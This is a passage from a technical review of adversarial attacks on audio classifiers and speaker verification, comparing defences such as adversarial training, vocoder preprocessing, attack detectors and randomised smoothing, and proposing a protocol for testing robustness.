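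An attacker who knows about this training can put the whole perturbation below 4 kHz. With this attack and an ε of 0.005, the error rates were 7.9% for the defended detector and 22.1% for the baseline. This result is encouraging, but the paper goes too far in saying it proves that the defence does not just rely on gradient masking. Limiting an attack to half the frequencies leaves it fewer options, so the best attack over all frequencies would do at least as much damage at the same ε.

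### Why FGSM examples are not enough

A network trained on FGSM examples can classify them correctly and still be vulnerable to PGD. In the earlier two-number example, FGSM's single step gave a margin of 1.3, while PGD could reach −1.3. Such a network already labels the FGSM example correctly and confidently, so training on that example changes little.

Training on FGSM examples can even cause this. If the loss includes only the FGSM example, training can lower it by making the margin curve near the clip, so that the first gradient points towards a harmless perturbation. That may be easier than making the model robust across the whole allowed region.

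In Joshi and colleagues' results, the network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.01 labelled 95.8% of recordings correctly under FGSM at that ε, but only 30.6% under BIM. Its accuracy without an attack was 71.9%, so FGSM made it more accurate. The gap was wider after training at ε = 0.1, with 46.4% accuracy on ordinary speech and 96.1% under FGSM. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. It may happen because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

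FGSM can also rank defences in the wrong order. At ε = 0.01, the undefended network kept 92.3% accuracy under FGSM, while the one trained on PGD examples kept 55.8%. Under BIM, the undefended network fell to 0% and the PGD-trained network kept 39.2%.

Training on PGD examples is safer, but passing a PGD test doesn't rule out other attacks. According to *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), a network that withstands PGD is conventionally considered robust to all other gradient-based attacks. Croce and Hein's tests of image networks, many of which had passed PGD tests, show why this assumption is risky.

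### Rebuilding the audio first

A preprocessing defence changes the audio before the classifier reads it. Joshi and colleagues tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses a spectrogram and reconstructs it, and a vocoder called Parallel WaveGAN, which generates a new waveform from a log-mel spectrogram. Both were trained on ordinary speech, so ideally they would reproduce the voice without the perturbation.

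If D(x) is the rebuilt clip, the gradient that an attacker needs is

∇ₓL(D(x), y) = J(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the rebuilt clip, and J(x) contains the slope of each output sample with respect to each input sample. An attacker's results depend on how much of this calculation they carry out:

- An attacker who ignores the defence computes the perturbation on the classifier alone. Joshi and colleagues left this attack out because it makes defences look better than they are.
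- An attacker who can run the defence but cannot compute its gradient can use g directly, as if D left the audio unchanged. This is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- An attacker with the defence's weights can back-propagate through it and get the exact gradient.

The results for the vocoder depended almost entirely on which gradient the attacker used:

| Defence | Gradient through the defence | No attack | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
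|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Autoencoder | Approximate | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 56.1% |
| Autoencoder | Exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder | Approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Random noise | – | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Noise, then vocoder | Approximate | 95.6% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
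| Noise, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.8% |

Phase probably explains much of the gap. A log-mel spectrogram doesn't contain phase, so the vocoder has to generate it. If the vocoder's tone is half a cycle out of phase with the original, the approximate gradient has the wrong sign, and the attacker makes the tone quieter instead of louder.

Random noise was a much better defence. Joshi and colleagues trained the network with added noise, then added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every test recording. For a clip with an RMS level of 0.1, this noise is 6 dB louder than the voice. Accuracy under BIM was 97.7% at ε = 0.01 but fell to 18.9% at ε = 0.1.

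These figures may still be optimistic. The noise also makes each gradient partly random, so a strong attack should average the gradient over several noise samples at every step. Longer attacks reduced the accuracy of the combined noise and vocoder defence further, to between 70% and 78% with 50 or 100 steps, even though the attacker had only the approximate gradient. Oddly, accuracy hardly differed between ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, so something besides the perturbation may have caused part of the drop.

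Speaker verification was harder to protect. BIM with the exact gradient and an ε of 0.001 raised the equal error rate to 50%, which is no better than guessing, whether or not the vocoder was used. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the vocoder lowered the error rate under attack to 27.9%, but raised the rate on unattacked speech from 3.1% to 21.3%.

Researchers are still developing preprocessing defences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in stages. Its tests pass both real and fake speech through the defence, so the results also reflect any damage the defence does to ordinary speech.

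Another recent defence, by Pizarro and colleagues, runs speech recognition models at a randomly chosen numerical precision, either 32 bits or one of two 16-bit formats. A perturbation that barely works at one precision may fail at another because of rounding. They report that this usually barely reduces accuracy on unattacked speech, but the word error rate of one model rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

With only three formats, an attacker can optimise for all of them by minimising the average of the three losses, which takes about three times the computation. Pizarro and colleagues test this attack and say that combining their method with an existing detector forces the attacker to add highly noticeable noise.

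### Detecting and naming the attack

A detector rejects suspicious clips instead of repairing them. The detector in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) first estimates the clean clip with a denoising network. It then subtracts this estimate from the input to estimate the perturbation, which a second network labels as an attack or ordinary noise.

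On eight attacks against one speaker network, the detector had an AUC of 0.982 and an equal error rate of 6.3%. At the threshold that gives this error rate, it would reject 63 of every 1,000 genuine clips. If attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

Another network identified the attack correctly 86.5% of the time. The eight choices were FGSM, its iterative version, and three versions each of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. It recognised 94.5% of FGSM clips but only 42.1% of those from L2 PGD, which it often confused with L1 PGD. A further network was 72.3% accurate at identifying which of four speaker models the attacker had used, compared with 25% for guessing.

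To test the detector on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers removed one attack at a time from its training data. The AUC on the removed attack was 0.98 for FGSM and L-infinity PGD, but 0.956 for L2 PGD and 0.916 for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper's summary reports a drop of at most 0.03 for unknown attacks, but that figure seems to come from test sets in which most of the attacks had also been in the training data.

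All these attacks targeted the speaker network and ignored the detector. An attacker with both sets of weights could minimise

max(m, d)

where m is the speaker network's margin and d is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an attack. Both must be negative for the attack to succeed. If m is −2 and d is 3, the attacker works on d and can let m rise, as long as it stays below zero. The 2024 results show that these attacks leave recognisable traces when nobody tries to hide them, which is useful for investigating an incident but weaker evidence of security.

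### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a label. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the clip and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If an attacker adds a perturbation with an L2 norm of r, that probability cannot fall below

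Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this theorem in 2019. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) gives a slightly stronger version that also uses the second most common label. The guarantee covers every attack, including those not yet invented, but applies only to the smoothed classifier.

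The guaranteed radius is small for audio. Suppose a one-second clip has an RMS level of 0.1, σ is 0.01 and p is 0.9. The radius is 0.01 × 1.28 = 0.0128. A perturbation of that size spread evenly over 16,000 samples has an RMS level of about 0.0001, which gives an SNR of 60 dB. The random noise added for smoothing is only 20 dB below the clip, so the classifier has to tolerate noise with about 100 times the amplitude of the perturbations the guarantee covers.

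Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, measured such guarantees for spoken commands and environmental sounds, using 10,000 noisy copies per clip:

| Dataset | σ | Clips correct with some guarantee | Median guarantee, as SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, one second | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 84.0 dB |
| Speech Commands, one second | 0.02 | 92.1% | 65.9 dB |
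| ESC-50, five seconds | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
| ESC-50, five seconds | 0.02 | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

These guarantees don't cover the attacks that have reduced accuracy close to zero. Prinz and Flexer's multi-scale attack had an SNR of about 40 dB, so its perturbations had roughly 20 times the amplitude covered by the largest median guarantee in the table.

The median radius was about 3.2σ in every row, which is the most that 10,000 copies can certify at the confidence level Park and colleagues used. A clip reaches this maximum only if every copy gets the same label, so the true radius may be larger for many clips. But ten times as many copies would raise the maximum by only about a fifth, so a much larger certified radius requires louder noise.

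Even with a unanimous vote, a one-second clip needs noise at an SNR of 8 dB to get a guarantee at 40 dB. For a ten-second clip, the noise must be 2 dB louder than the recording. The speaker network that Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned stayed accurate in even louder noise, so noise at these levels may be workable for some tasks. However, they used only one noisy copy of each recording, which gives no guarantee. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) reports that increasing the training noise for another speaker classifier led to very low accuracy and very weak guarantees.

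The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. On ESC-50 with σ = 0.02, 68.4% of clips had a guarantee when the noise was added to the log-mel spectrogram, compared with 65.5% when Park and colleagues added it to the waveform. The spectrogram guarantee covers only changes to spectrogram cells up to a certain size, and a quiet change to the waveform can exceed that limit, so the higher percentage does not mean better protection against altered recordings.

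### How to recognise gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined gradient masking in 2018 under the name of obfuscated gradients. Apart from the inflated logits of defensive distillation, its causes include rounding and random steps that change the gradient on every run. There are three common signs:

- **One step does more damage than many.** PGD could choose FGSM's perturbation, because it lies within the same limit. If FGSM does better, the PGD search has failed.
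- **Accuracy stays above zero at huge ε.** An ε of 2 allows the attacker to replace any clip with any other recording, so a working attack must eventually fool the classifier every time.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** Someone with the weights can run every black-box attack too, so access cannot be a disadvantage.

The vocoder results from Joshi and colleagues show the first two signs when the attacker uses the approximate gradient. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was 77.2% under FGSM but 92.3% under BIM, even though the perturbation could be 6 dB louder than a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. With the exact gradient, BIM reduced accuracy to 0.8%, so the attack had been at fault, as the signs suggested. Similarly, the network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 became more accurate under BIM as the attack's limit grew, from 22.2% at ε = 0.01 to 42.2% at ε = 0.2.

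A defence can show none of these signs and still do worse under a better attack. When the autoencoder was attacked using an approximate gradient, there were no obvious signs, since BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did and accuracy fell to about 1% at large ε. But at ε = 0.001, accuracy was 67.2% with the approximate gradient and only 35.3% with the exact one.

Some classifiers have no useful gradient by design. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) extract features from patches of a spectrogram and replace them with the nearest entries in a codebook. They then classify the result with a support vector machine, which separates classes by a wide margin. They suggest that support vector machines are harder to attack because they use fewer features. That may be true, but choosing the nearest codebook entry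 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a failed gradient attack on the whole system would not show that they are right.

### A test protocol

A convincing test starts with the threat model and then tries to break the defence:

1. **Attack the whole pipeline.** Add δ to the waveform and back-propagate through the front end, the defence and the classifier. Use an approximation only where a step has no useful gradient, and average over random steps. Check the gradient g by moving the clip a short distance h along a random direction u. The change in the loss should be close to h(g · u).
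2. **Attack the undefended classifier first.** If the attack fails there, fix it before testing the defence.
3. **Use a margin loss and tune the step size.** Try at least ε/10, ε/4 and ε/2, then double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. **Use several random starts.** Count a clip as robust only if every start fails.
5. **Add other kinds of attack.** Try FGSM, a smallest-perturbation attack, a black-box attack and perturbations from the undefended classifier. Combine all the results clip by clip.
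6. **Increase ε until accuracy reaches zero.** If it never does, look for gradient masking.
7. **Report accuracy together with SNR.** Include accuracy without an attack, accuracy under random noise at the same SNRs, and the number of clips.

This takes a lot of computation but is manageable. With 200 clips, three step sizes, five starts and 100 steps, PGD needs up to 300,000 forward and backward passes for each ε, which would take 10 to 55 hours at the speeds Bhattacharya and colleagues measured. Skipping clips on which an earlier run has already succeeded can reduce the time considerably.

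### Applying the protocol to LCANets++

Dibbo and colleagues designed LCANets++ to resist noise and attacks by making neurons compete. Each neuron in a competitive layer has a drive, which measures how well its pattern matches the input. Active neurons suppress others with similar patterns, and a neuron produces an output only if what remains of its drive exceeds a threshold. The layer therefore represents the input with few active neurons.

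Suppose two neurons have drives of 3 and 2.5, a similarity of 0.9 and a threshold of 1. The first neuron outputs 3 − 1 = 2 and suppresses the second by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. That leaves the second with 0.7, which is below the threshold, so it outputs zero. The gradient through it is also zero, even though a moderate increase in its drive, to just above 2.8, would activate it. Competitive layers could therefore cause gradient masking.

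The researchers compared an ordinary network with two convolutional layers to one that had competitive layers in their place. Both recognised three spoken words from MFCCs:

| ε | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | LCANets++, FGSM | LCANets++, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.01 | 43.9% | 38.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |
| 0.016 | 19.6% | 14.7% | 41.8% | 58.5% |
| 0.02 | 10.8% | 7.3% | 41.7% | 57.9% |
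| 0.03 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

The attack passes the second step of the protocol, since it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to about 2%. On LCANets++, however, FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD did at ε = 0.016 and above. Accuracy under PGD barely changed as ε tripled from 0.01 to 0.03. Both results suggest that PGD got stuck. The paper doesn't report PGD's step size, number of steps or number of starts, so it's hard to say why.

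The black-box test is also little help in judging the defence, because the attack did no more damage than Gaussian noise of the same nominal size, even on the undefended network. Dibbo and colleagues trained a substitute network and used it to compute the perturbations. At ε = 0.05, LCANets++ was 90.5% accurate under the attack and 90.0% accurate under noise, while the ordinary network was 86.0% and 85.6% accurate.

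Accuracy could be much lower if a clip counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under both FGSM and PGD. At ε = 0.016, the model classified 41.8% of clips correctly under FGSM and 58.5% under PGD. If neither attack corrected a misclassified clip, it classified between 5.3% and 41.8% correctly under both. The attacks also don't meet the first and last steps of the protocol, because they changed MFCCs instead of the waveform and were reported without SNRs.

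LCANets++ handles ordinary background noise better than the small network it replaces, with 76.8% accuracy at an SNR of 15 dB compared with 69.2%. The standard attacks, as Dibbo and colleagues ran them, were also less effective against competitive layers, but this doesn't establish that fewer harmful perturbations exist. A simple next test would be to start PGD from FGSM's result, use a margin loss and keep the most damaging point, so that the attack does at least as much damage as FGSM alone.
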